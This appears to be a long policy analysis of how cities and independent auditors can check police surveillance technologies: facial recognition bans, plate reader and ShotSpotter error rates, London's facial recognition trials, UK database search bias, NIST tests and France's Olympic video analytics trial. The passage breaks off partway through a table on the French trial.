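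Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. When police in Miami used it to arrest protesters, the arrest reports cited only "investigative means", and defence lawyers learned from NBC that it had been used. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about a search, on the theory that it is a lead rather than evidence. The breaches that became public took years to emerge. San Francisco's police made their requests in 2020 and 2021, but the Board of Supervisors did not receive the summary until 2023. The alerts in New Orleans continued for about two years, even though they led to arrests.

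Still, the bans probably reduced use. The five known requests in San Francisco and 13 known searches for Austin are few for large departments, which would probably run far more with their own software, though the true totals may be higher. A ban can also make an illegal search less useful. Boudin, for example, was wary of prosecuting cases that might have relied on one.

Milwaukee's police imposed a more recent ban on themselves. In February 2026, more than 60 residents attended a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department. Under questioning, police leaders revealed that they were still using facial recognition while a policy to limit it was being drafted, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). The next day, Chief Jeffrey Norman announced a ban. The department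 still thought the technology was useful but said "public trust is far more valuable", according to WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026).

WisPolitics reported that the ACLU of Wisconsin welcomed the decision but said Norman still had to prove that the department would comply. Seven months later, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026) reported that Milwaukee police no longer used the technology, though cases involving past searches were still in the courts. The reported compliance is promising, but the ban is a department directive, so a chief can withdraw it without a public vote.

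### What a ban that can be checked would contain

EFF's advice on wording a ban is "Don't use it, don't outsource it". A ban should therefore cover the city's own searches and any results it gets from other agencies, businesses or nonprofits. It should also cover live alerts sent to an officer's phone, whether or not the city pays for them.

Unsolicited results are harder to handle. The director of the Northern California centre said that if the centre identified a possible murder suspect, "we are not just going to sit on it". A city could require every bulletin it sends to state that its police cannot accept facial recognition results. It could also require officers to record any result that arrives anyway, who sent it and what they did next. Without such records, an exception like the one in New Orleans' 2020 law is almost impossible to check, because nobody can tell an unsolicited result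 from one that an officer requested by phone.

Someone outside the police department should check whether officers follow the ban, using more than the department's own files. Emails between Austin's and Leander's police, for example, contained evidence of Austin's searches. Each year, an auditor could ask neighbouring departments, state police and regional intelligence centres for every search they ran for the city's officers, then compare the answers with the city's records. Private operators could refuse to cooperate, so the city would need to forbid officers from accepting their alerts without a contract that gives the auditor access.

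Defendants should also learn when facial recognition helped identify them, so that their lawyers have a reason and a chance to check whether the police followed the law. The penalties should suit a search that has already happened, as does the rule in the ACLU's model ordinance that keeps unlawfully collected data out of court. A 30-day period for corrections does not suit such a search.

Under a strict ban, the police will lose some useful leads, and a council should decide in advance whether any emergency justifies an exception. Austin lets its city manager approve one when there is imminent danger. If those approvals were in writing, an auditor could compare them with the searches that neighbouring agencies reported, and any search without an approval would be a breach.

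## Audits of plate readers and gunshot detectors

An auditor can catch a forbidden search by comparing two agencies' records. To check whether a product works as its vendor claims, the auditor needs a record of what officers found when they responded to its alerts. Plate readers and gunshot detectors should be easy to check, because an officer can look at the plate on the car or search the street for casings. But many police departments record little about what follows an alert, and vendors' boldest accuracy claims depend on customers reporting mistakes.

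### The Los Angeles figures

In a July 2026 review, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General tried to determine the outcomes of the city's plate reader alerts from August and September 2025. It counted 337 alerts that led to the recovery of stolen vehicles and 68 that led to 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hot list, but further investigation showed that the vehicle was not stolen.

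Several news outlets added the 337 and the 161 and reported an error rate of 32.3% (161 of 498). If those two months were typical, the underlying rate would be between about 28% and 36%, allowing for sampling error. Dividing the same 161 alerts by other totals in the review gives very different results.

| What to divide the 161 alerts by | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries plus "not stolen" findings | 498 | 32.3% |
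| Different plates that set off in-car alerts | 5,911 | 2.7% |
| All in-car alerts, including duplicates | 50,183 | 0.3% |
| All plate readings | 210,568,103 | 0.76 per million |

The 32.3% figure comes closest to a false alert share for the alerts that police pursued, but it may be slightly too high. The inspector general described the 337 recoveries as "without incident", so they may not include the 68 alerts that led to arrests. Adding those alerts to the total would lower the share to about 28%.

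The 2.7% and 0.3% figures treat every alert that officers did not pursue as correct, although nobody established whether those cars were stolen. In the per-million figure, the 161 alerts came only from cameras inside police cars, but the 210 million readings appear to come from all the department's cameras, including those on poles and roofs. A proper per-million rate would require the number of readings from the in-car cameras alone, which the review does not give.

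### Which vendor and which failure?

Los Angeles police use plate readers from three vendors. Axon, best known for Tasers and body cameras, supplies the cameras inside about 1,500 police cars. Motorola supplies 140 roof-mounted cameras and others on poles and trailers. Flock's 138 cameras all stood on poles.

The inspector general took the outcomes from Axon's in-car application, so the 161 alerts concern Axon's equipment. Motorola's roof cameras do not log what officers did after an alert, and the data did not include Flock's pole cameras. Police use Flock's software to search the readings that Axon's cameras collect.

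The hot list was at fault in these cases. Officers had confirmed that the plates matched, so misreading was again not the problem. The inspector general did not break down the causes of the 161 errors. The police blamed other agencies and vehicle owners for delays in clearing old entries, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The review includes no count of misread plates, so it cannot confirm or refute any vendor's claim about its cameras' accuracy.

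Much of the press coverage got this wrong. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed both the 161 alerts and the 32.3% error rate to Flock. Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) did much the same, citing the 161 alerts in an item about Flock's contract. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* was more careful and warned readers not to blame Flock alone, but it still described the finding as covering the city's whole plate reader programme.

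The inspector general's review does not show how many of the 161 alerts led to stops. Some probably did, but an officer can discover an outdated record by checking the database before stopping anyone, or can find the car parked and empty. 404 Media correctly explained that the city had three vendors, but its report that police had pulled over 161 innocent people went beyond the review's findings.

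The confusion mattered because the city was choosing between vendors. It let its Flock agreement lapse the day after the inspector general finished the review. That September the police were pursuing a ten-year contract with Axon, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). A council member who relied on the headlines would have seen the false alerts as a reason to prefer Axon.

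### What officers did not record

Axon's application lets an officer choose one outcome from a list, such as "arrest – felony" or "not stolen". If the officer chooses nothing, the application records "no action taken". That was the entry for 4,575 alerts, and the data don't show whether the officer decided not to act or skipped the question.

When several police cars answer the same call, each may enter a different outcome. The inspector general found 1,182 alerts for which the recorded action did not match what happened. The review's categories also overlap, since the 4,575 alerts with no action, the 1,182 with inaccurate entries, the 161 "not stolen" findings and the 337 recoveries add up to 6,255, more than the 5,911 plates they came from. The inspector general warned that the data was not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

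The inspector general's staff had better evidence on the arrests. They watched body camera recordings, read the incident reports, and found that officers had used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops. The review gives no such figure for the 161 cars that were not stolen. Body camera recordings might show how many of those cars police stopped, and how many of the drivers they ordered out at gunpoint.

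The police commission approved the inspector general's recommendation for a standard way to document every stop that begins with an alert, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). At the same meeting, Commander Randy Goddard called plate readers "a proven public safety tool". The 337 recovered vehicles show that the alerts are useful, but without records for the roof and pole cameras, the department cannot tell which of its three systems is worth keeping.

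### Flock's accuracy claims

Flock had not commented on the review when Straight Arrow News published its story. The company said it hoped to clear up "misconceptions" and resume its work with the department. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, chief executive Garrett Langley responded to the wider complaint about wrongful stops by blaming the FBI's national crime database, which has no automatic way for one police department to correct another's outdated entry. Flock lets a department suppress a bad entry, but only for its own officers, so the driver can still trigger an alert in the next town.

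Langley also said that officers question fewer than one in a million alerts. Flock's website gives a figure of nine in a million, which Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify.

Records from Roseville, California, make both numbers hard to accept as measures of accuracy. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports that the Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 Flock alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies from 2023 and 2024. The department found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, came from misread plates. If only nine alerts in a million were wrong, Flock would have to send about 112 million alerts to produce that many errors. The most likely explanation is that Flock counts an alert as an error only if a user marks it wrong in its system. An alert that officers ignore, or that a dispatcher rejects without marking it, would then count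 as accurate.

Officers may often have no time to mark errors. Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot list alerts in 2025, according to *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, an article on the motoring site Guessing Headlights that cites a police report. Police reportedly left some stolen vehicle alerts switched off because there were so many alerts.

Flock called Roseville's deployment unusual. The city had asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid capturing faces. It used older hardware and mounted the cameras higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. These are reasonable explanations for poor images, so the 71% figure is not an estimate for other cities. Flock also said the cameras had improved significantly, but the police disagreed, according to Business Insider's reporting, which Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's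 AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes. One driver's plate set off six false alerts because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8, so a few plates can account for many errors.

None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest. When an alert comes in, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. An officer must then see the actual plate and read it back to the dispatcher. This procedure protects drivers, and because someone looks at every alert, it also allowed Roseville to count its errors.

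Flock's other accuracy figures, which are for plate readings rather than alerts, have ranged from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. They vary partly because some count characters and others count whole plates. The company says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If errors are independent, a camera that reads exactly 96% of characters correctly will get a whole seven-character plate right only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75). Flock has also claimed to read 93 of every 100 plates accurately, which would require getting about 99% of characters right.

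Neither figure is enough to predict what share of alerts will be wrong, because that also depends on how rare wanted cars are. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the crisis public relations firm Red Banyan, gives an example in which one car in 1,000 is wanted and the software misreads one in 400 of the others as a plate on the hot list. A million readings would then produce about 1,000 correct alerts and 2,500 false ones, so about 71% of alerts would be false. Langley told The Drive that Flock withholds an alert when the software's confidence in a character is too low, which should reduce such errors, but declined to give the threshold.

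An alert can also be wrong when the camera reads the plate correctly and the hot list entry is recent. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded Joel Feder, an editor at The Drive, and his wife in a car park. A Los Angeles County sheriff's station had listed a stolen plate as 34DTM, leaving out two small digits, and Feder's test car had the plate 34 10 DTM. Flock's software treats a partial match as a match because police often know only part of a plate, according to the company's explanation in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Flock trains officers to compare the full plates before acting, but Plymouth's officers did not notice the difference.

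Such cases seldom appear in statistics. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (Institute for Justice, 2026) used news stories and court records and initially found 27 wrongful stops, detentions or arrests since 2018 that involved fixed plate readers. Camera misreads caused about a third, and police mistakes caused the rest. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two-thirds of the cases. The true number is probably much higher, since most people who drive away from a mistaken stop do not sue or call a reporter.

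Oak Park, Illinois, was the only place the institute found that regularly published its errors. In a typical reporting period, police released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert. This resembles the Los Angeles figure but is easier to interpret because Oak Park counted stops. In 2025 the village's oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation, and Oak Park ended its contract that August.

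### How ShotSpotter counts to 97%

Officers who respond to a gunshot detector's alert often find nothing that shows whether it was right. ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, has advertised an accuracy rate of 97% across its customers from 2019 to 2021, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company calculates these rates from the errors that police departments report, including missed gunshots. If it sends 1,000 alerts and police report 30 errors, the accuracy rate is 97%, regardless of how often officers found evidence of gunfire.

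SoundThinking paid Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm, to review the figure. Edgeworth confirmed it using SoundThinking's records and found that it did not depend much on how often different customers reported possible errors. This weakens the objection that the figure is high only because some departments do not report errors. But even diligent departments can report only the errors they recognise, and officers who find an empty street usually do not know whether the alert was false.

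In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined how often an alert led police to evidence of a gun crime. Between January 2020 and May 2021, ShotSpotter sent the city 50,176 alerts for probable gunshots. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related offence for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%.

About 8,300 of the alerts had no recorded outcome, but leaving those out raises the figure only to 10.9%. Missing records were a bigger problem when the inspector general looked at what officers did on the street. Only about 2% of alerts matched a written report of an investigatory stop, so either officers rarely stopped anyone after an alert, or they made stops that nobody could trace back to one. The inspector general also found that some officers cited frequent ShotSpotter alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or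 searching someone there, so the system affected those people even if there was no alert that day.

SoundThinking replied, correctly, that the lack of physical evidence did not mean there had been no gunfire. The inspector general had not claimed otherwise. The 9.1% figure measures how often alerts help police document a gun crime, not how often the software recognises a gunshot.

### One month in New York

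New York's police department classes each gunshot alert as confirmed, unfounded (the police determined that there was no shooting) or unconfirmed. In June 2024 the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, published an audit of alerts from eight months in 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed a shooting for between 8% and 20% of alerts, depending on the month.

In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Any estimate of the system's accuracy that month depends almost entirely on how one counts the unconfirmed alerts.

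| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as gunshots | (122 + 771) / 940 | 95% |
| Leave them out | 122 / (122 + 47) | 72% |
| Count them as false alerts | 122 / 940 | 13% |

SoundThinking's method is close to the calculation that gives 95%, while many critics use the one that gives 13%. The records show only that between 5% and 87% of alerts were false. The contract's 90% performance standard did not resolve this, because it did not count unconfirmed alerts as errors. ShotSpotter could therefore meet the standard in most of the city while police found evidence of a shooting in fewer than one in five cases.

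Police may find no evidence of a real shooting for several reasons. A revolver keeps its spent casings, and a gun fired inside a car may drop them on the seat. Casings are small and easy to miss in grass or at night. The shooter may pick them up, and witnesses may have left or may not want to talk to the police. An alert can also give a location some distance from the shooter. But police would also find no evidence of a shooting if the sound came from a firework or a backfiring engine.

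In *The Geography, Incidence, and Underreporting of Gun Violence*, Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac (2016) compared ShotSpotter data with emergency calls and estimated that only 12% of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call about shots. The estimate assumes that the ShotSpotter incidents were real gunfire, so it cannot show that they were. Supporters nevertheless cite it as evidence that the system detects shootings that nobody reports.

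The New York figures do allow one test of the company's position. If 95% of the June 2023 alerts were real gunshots, officers found confirmation for only 122 of 893, or about one in seven. If officers can normally confirm half of all real shootings, only about 244 of the alerts were gunshots, and roughly three-quarters were false. Resolving the dispute requires knowing how often real gunfire leaves evidence that police can find. A department could estimate this by checking how often responding officers found casings or a witness after shootings recorded on camera, but neither city's audit did so.

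### Did the audits change anything?

Chicago kept ShotSpotter for three years after its inspector general's report. Brandon Johnson promised during the 2023 mayoral campaign to end the contract, and announced in February 2024 that the city would not renew it. The city council voted twice by large margins to keep the service, the second time by 33 to 14, but Johnson maintained that the council could not force the mayor to sign a contract. The city switched the system off on 22 September 2024.

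Supporters on the council argued that ShotSpotter brings police to gunshot victims when nobody has called 911. A low confirmation rate does not refute this argument, because the system can still lead police to some victims even if most alerts are false. But that benefit has to be weighed against the time officers spend on the other alerts. In New York, Comptroller Brad Lander found that police spent about 427 hours in June 2023 investigating alerts they did not confirm. He recommended that the city not renew its contract without a fuller assessment, but the police disputed his criticism and renewed the contract that December.

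Researchers have since measured some of these effects without having to decide which alerts were real. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares compared Chicago's police districts as ShotSpotter reached them at different times. After it arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to the most urgent 911 calls, and officers reached the scene almost two minutes later than before. The delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty, which is consistent with alerts keeping them busy. Arrests from those 911 calls also became about 9% less likely.

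In *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (2024), Eric Piza and colleagues compared the part of the city that had ShotSpotter with similar areas that did not. Police collected more ballistic evidence where the system operated, but gun violence did not fall. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large metropolitan counties and also found no significant effect on gun homicides. A city that bought ShotSpotter to collect evidence may therefore have a better case for keeping it than one that bought it to reduce violence.

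### Which claims a city can check

Outside bodies could test some claims about plate readers and gunshot detectors with ordinary police records, but testing other claims requires access that vendors control or evidence that nobody collected.

| Claim | Who can check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras read plates correctly | The city or an independent laboratory | A random sample of photographs, with the text the software produced |
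| A plate reader alert concerns a car that police still want | An inspector general | The hot list entry, the date it should have ended and the outcome of each alert |
| Gunshot alerts lead police to evidence | An inspector general or comptroller | Dispatch records that link each alert to a case report |
| Gunshot alerts are real gunshots | Independent acoustic experts, with the vendor's cooperation | Original recordings and tests with known sounds |
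| Gunshot detectors reduce shootings | Researchers | Dates and areas of coverage, and crime records from before and after |

Plate reading is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the photograph with the text. A city should sample readings that did not cause an alert as well as those that did. Otherwise it will find false alerts like Roseville's but miss the wanted cars that the system failed to flag. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* itself advises buyers to measure during a trial how many plates a camera captures and how accurately it reads them.

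The independent research firm IPVM tested Flock's cameras in 2021 and found that they misidentified the plate's state in about one reading in ten. IPVM says Flock then blocked it from buying more cameras to test. IPVM later noted that the ACLU cited Flock in March 2024 when it urged communities to reject surveillance products whose makers do not allow independent evaluation.

A city can test a gunshot detector by safely firing a gun at known places and times and counting how many shots the system reports. Researchers did this in Redwood City, California, in the 1990s, and an early version of ShotSpotter detected about 80% of the test shots. This kind of test measures missed shots, but to measure false alerts, the testers would also need to set off fireworks and make other loud noises without telling the company's reviewers which sounds were which.

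A council has the most power to demand such tests and the related records before it signs a contract. It could require the vendor to supply recordings or photographs for a random sample of alerts, and officers to enter an outcome for every alert they answer. The choices should include "unknown" so that a blank entry never counts as a success.

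## Tests of facial recognition and video analytics

Facial recognition is harder to check than a plate reader because its error rate depends on the match threshold, the watchlist, the camera and the crowd as well as the software. A laboratory can hold these conditions fixed and measure errors precisely, but the police change them whenever they move a camera or add names to a watchlist. London's police and their critics have argued about live facial recognition for years, often quoting different error rates for the same cameras.

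### London's first error rates

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six. Fussey and Murray, both University of Essex academics, watched from the control rooms and joined officers on the street. Their study had outside research funding, though some news reports said the Met had commissioned it.

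The analysis covered 42 alerts. For each one, officers compared the camera image with the watchlist photo. They dismissed 16 alerts and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight had been matched correctly to the watchlist and 14 had not.

Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, or in 34 of 42 alerts. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, took this to mean that four in five of the people flagged were innocent. But nobody checked 20 of those 34 alerts against an identity document, and some of them may have been correct, so the share of false alerts depends on how the 20 are counted.

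| What counts as a false alert | Calculation | False alert share |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that an identity check proved wrong | 14 / 42 | 33% |
| Only those that officers dismissed | 16 / 42 | 38% |
| Those proved wrong, leaving out unchecked alerts | 14 / 22 | 64% |
| Everything that nobody proved right | 34 / 42 | 81% |

The 38% figure follows an earlier review of trials in South Wales in treating the officers' judgment as correct. That assumption is hard to defend here, since officers were wrong about 14 of the 22 people they stopped. The actual share of false alerts was between 33% and 81%, and probably towards the upper end, because some of the alerts officers dismissed would have been obvious mismatches of age or sex.

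Thompson reported that the Met attacked the findings, although it had passed up a chance to reply to the draft. The Met preferred to divide errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave a rate of about one in 1,000, according to press reports at the time. Both sides' numbers could be true. If officers were right about the 16 alerts they dismissed, there were at least 30 false alerts. At a rate of one in 1,000, 30 errors would mean that the cameras had scanned about 30,000 faces, which is plausible for six deployments with cameras that scan thousands of faces an hour.

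Fussey and Murray did not choose between the two methods, but they found that the number of alerts was a poor guide to performance. The police used the same watchlist of 2,226 people on two consecutive days in Soho and got five alerts on the first day and nine on the second. The watchlists also contained outdated information because officers had to assemble them by hand from several databases. The system correctly matched some people who were listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Police then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list.

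The trials also had no clear plan for testing whether the technology was useful to the police. A trial in Berlin had used a watchlist of volunteers, so researchers knew who should trigger an alert and could count the misses. The Met put some of its own staff on a separate "blue" list for this purpose, but its main watchlist was of people it wanted to find. This mixed an experiment with a police operation. In research, a person who avoids the camera is declining to take part, but a police officer may find the same behaviour suspicious. The Register (2019) reported that the Met fined a man who covered his face during one of the tests.

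### London's error rates since 2023

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software used by the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that the live system recognised 89% of the test subjects at a threshold of 0.6. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

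At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged Black people more often than others. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* emphasised that at some settings there was no statistically significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British campaign group, replied that the test had confirmed the system's bias and left police to choose settings that would reduce it. Both describe the result fairly. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy accepted that accuracy had improved substantially, but its *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) called for more oversight.

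A finding of no significant difference between groups is also weak evidence of equal error rates when errors are rare. If a test produces only two or three false matches, chance could explain almost any split between the groups.

The Met's own figures are now far better than in 2019. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces and deployments led to 962 arrests. There were ten false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Met's commissioner later cited 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year".

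This time the share of alerts that were false is also low, at most about 1% if each arrest came from a separate correct alert. The critics' 2019 figure is therefore out of date, however false alerts are counted.

The false alert rate on London's streets is about 50 times lower than the one in 6,000 that NPL measured at a threshold of 0.6. A higher threshold could explain much of the gap, but it would also make the system miss more people on the watchlist. The Met's announcement includes no estimate of how many of them walked past without an alert.

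Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and the Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Checking this properly would require the ethnic mix of both the crowd and the watchlist at each deployment. If a quarter of the passers-by were Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black would be only about one in 2,400. If half were Black, the chance would be about one in 18. The watchlist matters too because people tend to be mistaken for others who look like them.

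The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, tried facial recognition at some of London's busiest stations in 2026. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives the results up to June. The force's false alert rate was almost the same as the Met's.

| | Met, year to September 2025 | British Transport Police, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
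| Faces scanned | more than 3 million | more than 330,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| Correct alerts | at least 962, if each arrest had its own alert | 0 |
| False alert rate | about 0.0003% | about 0.0003% |
| False alert share | about 1% or less | 100% |

In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that by September the railway trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with only one false match and no arrests that came directly from the technology. A police force could truthfully advertise this system as extremely accurate, even though it had found almost nobody the police were looking for.

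As false alerts have become rarer, the debate has shifted to correct alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025) said that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual report were not wanted for arrest. The Met's watchlists also include people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had broken their conditions. The software also identified the other 27 correctly, and some Londoners will think those stops worthwhile, but accuracy tests cannot determine whether those people should have been on the watchlist.

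The Met also claims that the technology reduced crime. It fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon, in south London, for six months from October 2025, and made more than 170 arrests. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. This claim has the same weakness as San Diego's claims about car theft, because it includes no figures for similar areas without cameras.

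### The national database search

British police also use retrospective facial recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. The Home Office, the interior ministry for England and Wales, commissioned the test from NPL, and the government published it in December 2025. The German company Cognitec makes the software.

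The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test in which software searched for the faces of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets in a database of about 180,000 images. Nearly all the images were real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and the software ranked them first in 3,510. In another 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match the software returned was false.

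In the table below, the false positive rate is the share of searches in the second group that returned at least one person above the threshold. The second column gives the share of searches in the first group in which the system found the right person.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
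| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database produced an innocent candidate about one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for a white woman. At 0.9, no search produced a false positive, but the system missed more of the people it should have found. It missed Black subjects most often (13%, compared with 9% of white and 2% of Asian subjects).

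A false positive puts at risk someone in the database who resembles the suspect. Most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the search image, so the choice of whom to search for affects who else comes under suspicion. NPL found that the mix of search images could affect the list of candidates more than the software's bias did. With no threshold, white men would make up 13% of the top-ranked wrong candidates if there were equal numbers of searches for each group, and 47% if the searches matched the pattern of arrests in England and Wales.

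The police database has about 100 times as many images as NPL used, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. The test images were also mostly sharp and well framed, while police often search with frames from security cameras. NPL did not test the officers who review the results. Its findings are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't measure how many innocent people police searches return.

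### Who knew, and what changed?

In 2022, the Home Office's own tests found more false positives for women than for men and differences between ethnic groups. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal police documents to trace the police response. Police chiefs received NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

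The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The police treated this as a loss of useful leads, but in NPL's laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If real searches followed the same pattern, most of the lost leads were false. Alternatively, correct matches may score much lower with real police images than in the laboratory, and the laboratory's 99% success rate would then be a poor guide to everyday police work. The police could find out which explanation is right by following up a random sample of the lost matches.

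The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the government's published summary suggests it was about 0.8 or lower, where the bias is clear. The summary states that the "operational setting" found the right person in over 99% of searches, and in NPL's results that happens only at those thresholds. The summary says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

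The bodies that were supposed to oversee the police did not know about the bias for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of it only a week before responding in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called this "disappointing" given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. APCC (2025), the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said that if nobody had been harmed, this was "more by luck than design". By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

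The government has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that software too, and the Home Office says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police reissued their guidance, and the Home Office asked the national police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches.

The Home Office's main reassurance was that trained officers check every result. In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further evidence. Some had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, adds that the inspectors found officers relying too heavily on matches in only a small number of cases.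 They also said that problems with bias in the algorithm remained. These findings and the 14 mistaken stops in the Essex study are reason to test the officers' review as carefully as the software. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) reports a similar view from a 2023 workshop on police facial recognition and recommends assessing human inspection and data management along with the algorithm.

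### What the American vendor tests measure

Companies that sell facial recognition often cite their ranking in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer sends in its software, and NIST runs it on large collections of government photographs that the developer has never seen. In one set of tests, the software compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In another, it searches a database for a matching face, which is closer to police work.

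NIST compares products by measuring how often each one misses a true match at a fixed false positive rate. This is fairer than letting each company choose its own threshold. NIST also prevents companies from training their software on the test images, and it publishes the results for everyone who enters.

Rankings vary by type of photograph, so a company can often find a test in which it did well. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the database search rankings in September, soon after first doing impressively in the other tests. A police force would learn from this that the software handles NIST's photographs well, but not whether anyone has ever used it successfully on a street.

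In 2019 NIST found that false match rates for many products differed between ethnic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. The latest results still show disparities, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

These tests leave out most of what changed the results in Britain, including a police force's chosen threshold, its watchlist, the position of its cameras and the skill of its officers. A force may also have bought an older version than the one ranked. Cognitec's software in the national database dated from a 2021 upgrade, so a good result for a newer product would have been irrelevant to the people the older software flagged.

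### France's Olympic trial

Before testing video analytics, the tester has to decide what counts as a correct alert. La Quadrature du Net cites Jaguar, a French program that can flag "frequent stops" or people moving too slowly. Software could detect every slow walker without error and still never find a crime. The group argues that no behaviour is suspicious in itself and that such settings mostly single out people who live or work on the street.

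France's 2023 Olympic law avoided some of this by limiting the trial to eight kinds of event and forbidding facial recognition. It also required an independent evaluation. The evaluation committee, chaired by the senior administrative judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in early 2025 that results varied widely with the task, the operator and camera position.

| Task | Result in the trial | What makes it easy or hard |
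|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a closed area | Among the best | The operator draws a line, and a person either crosses it or does not |
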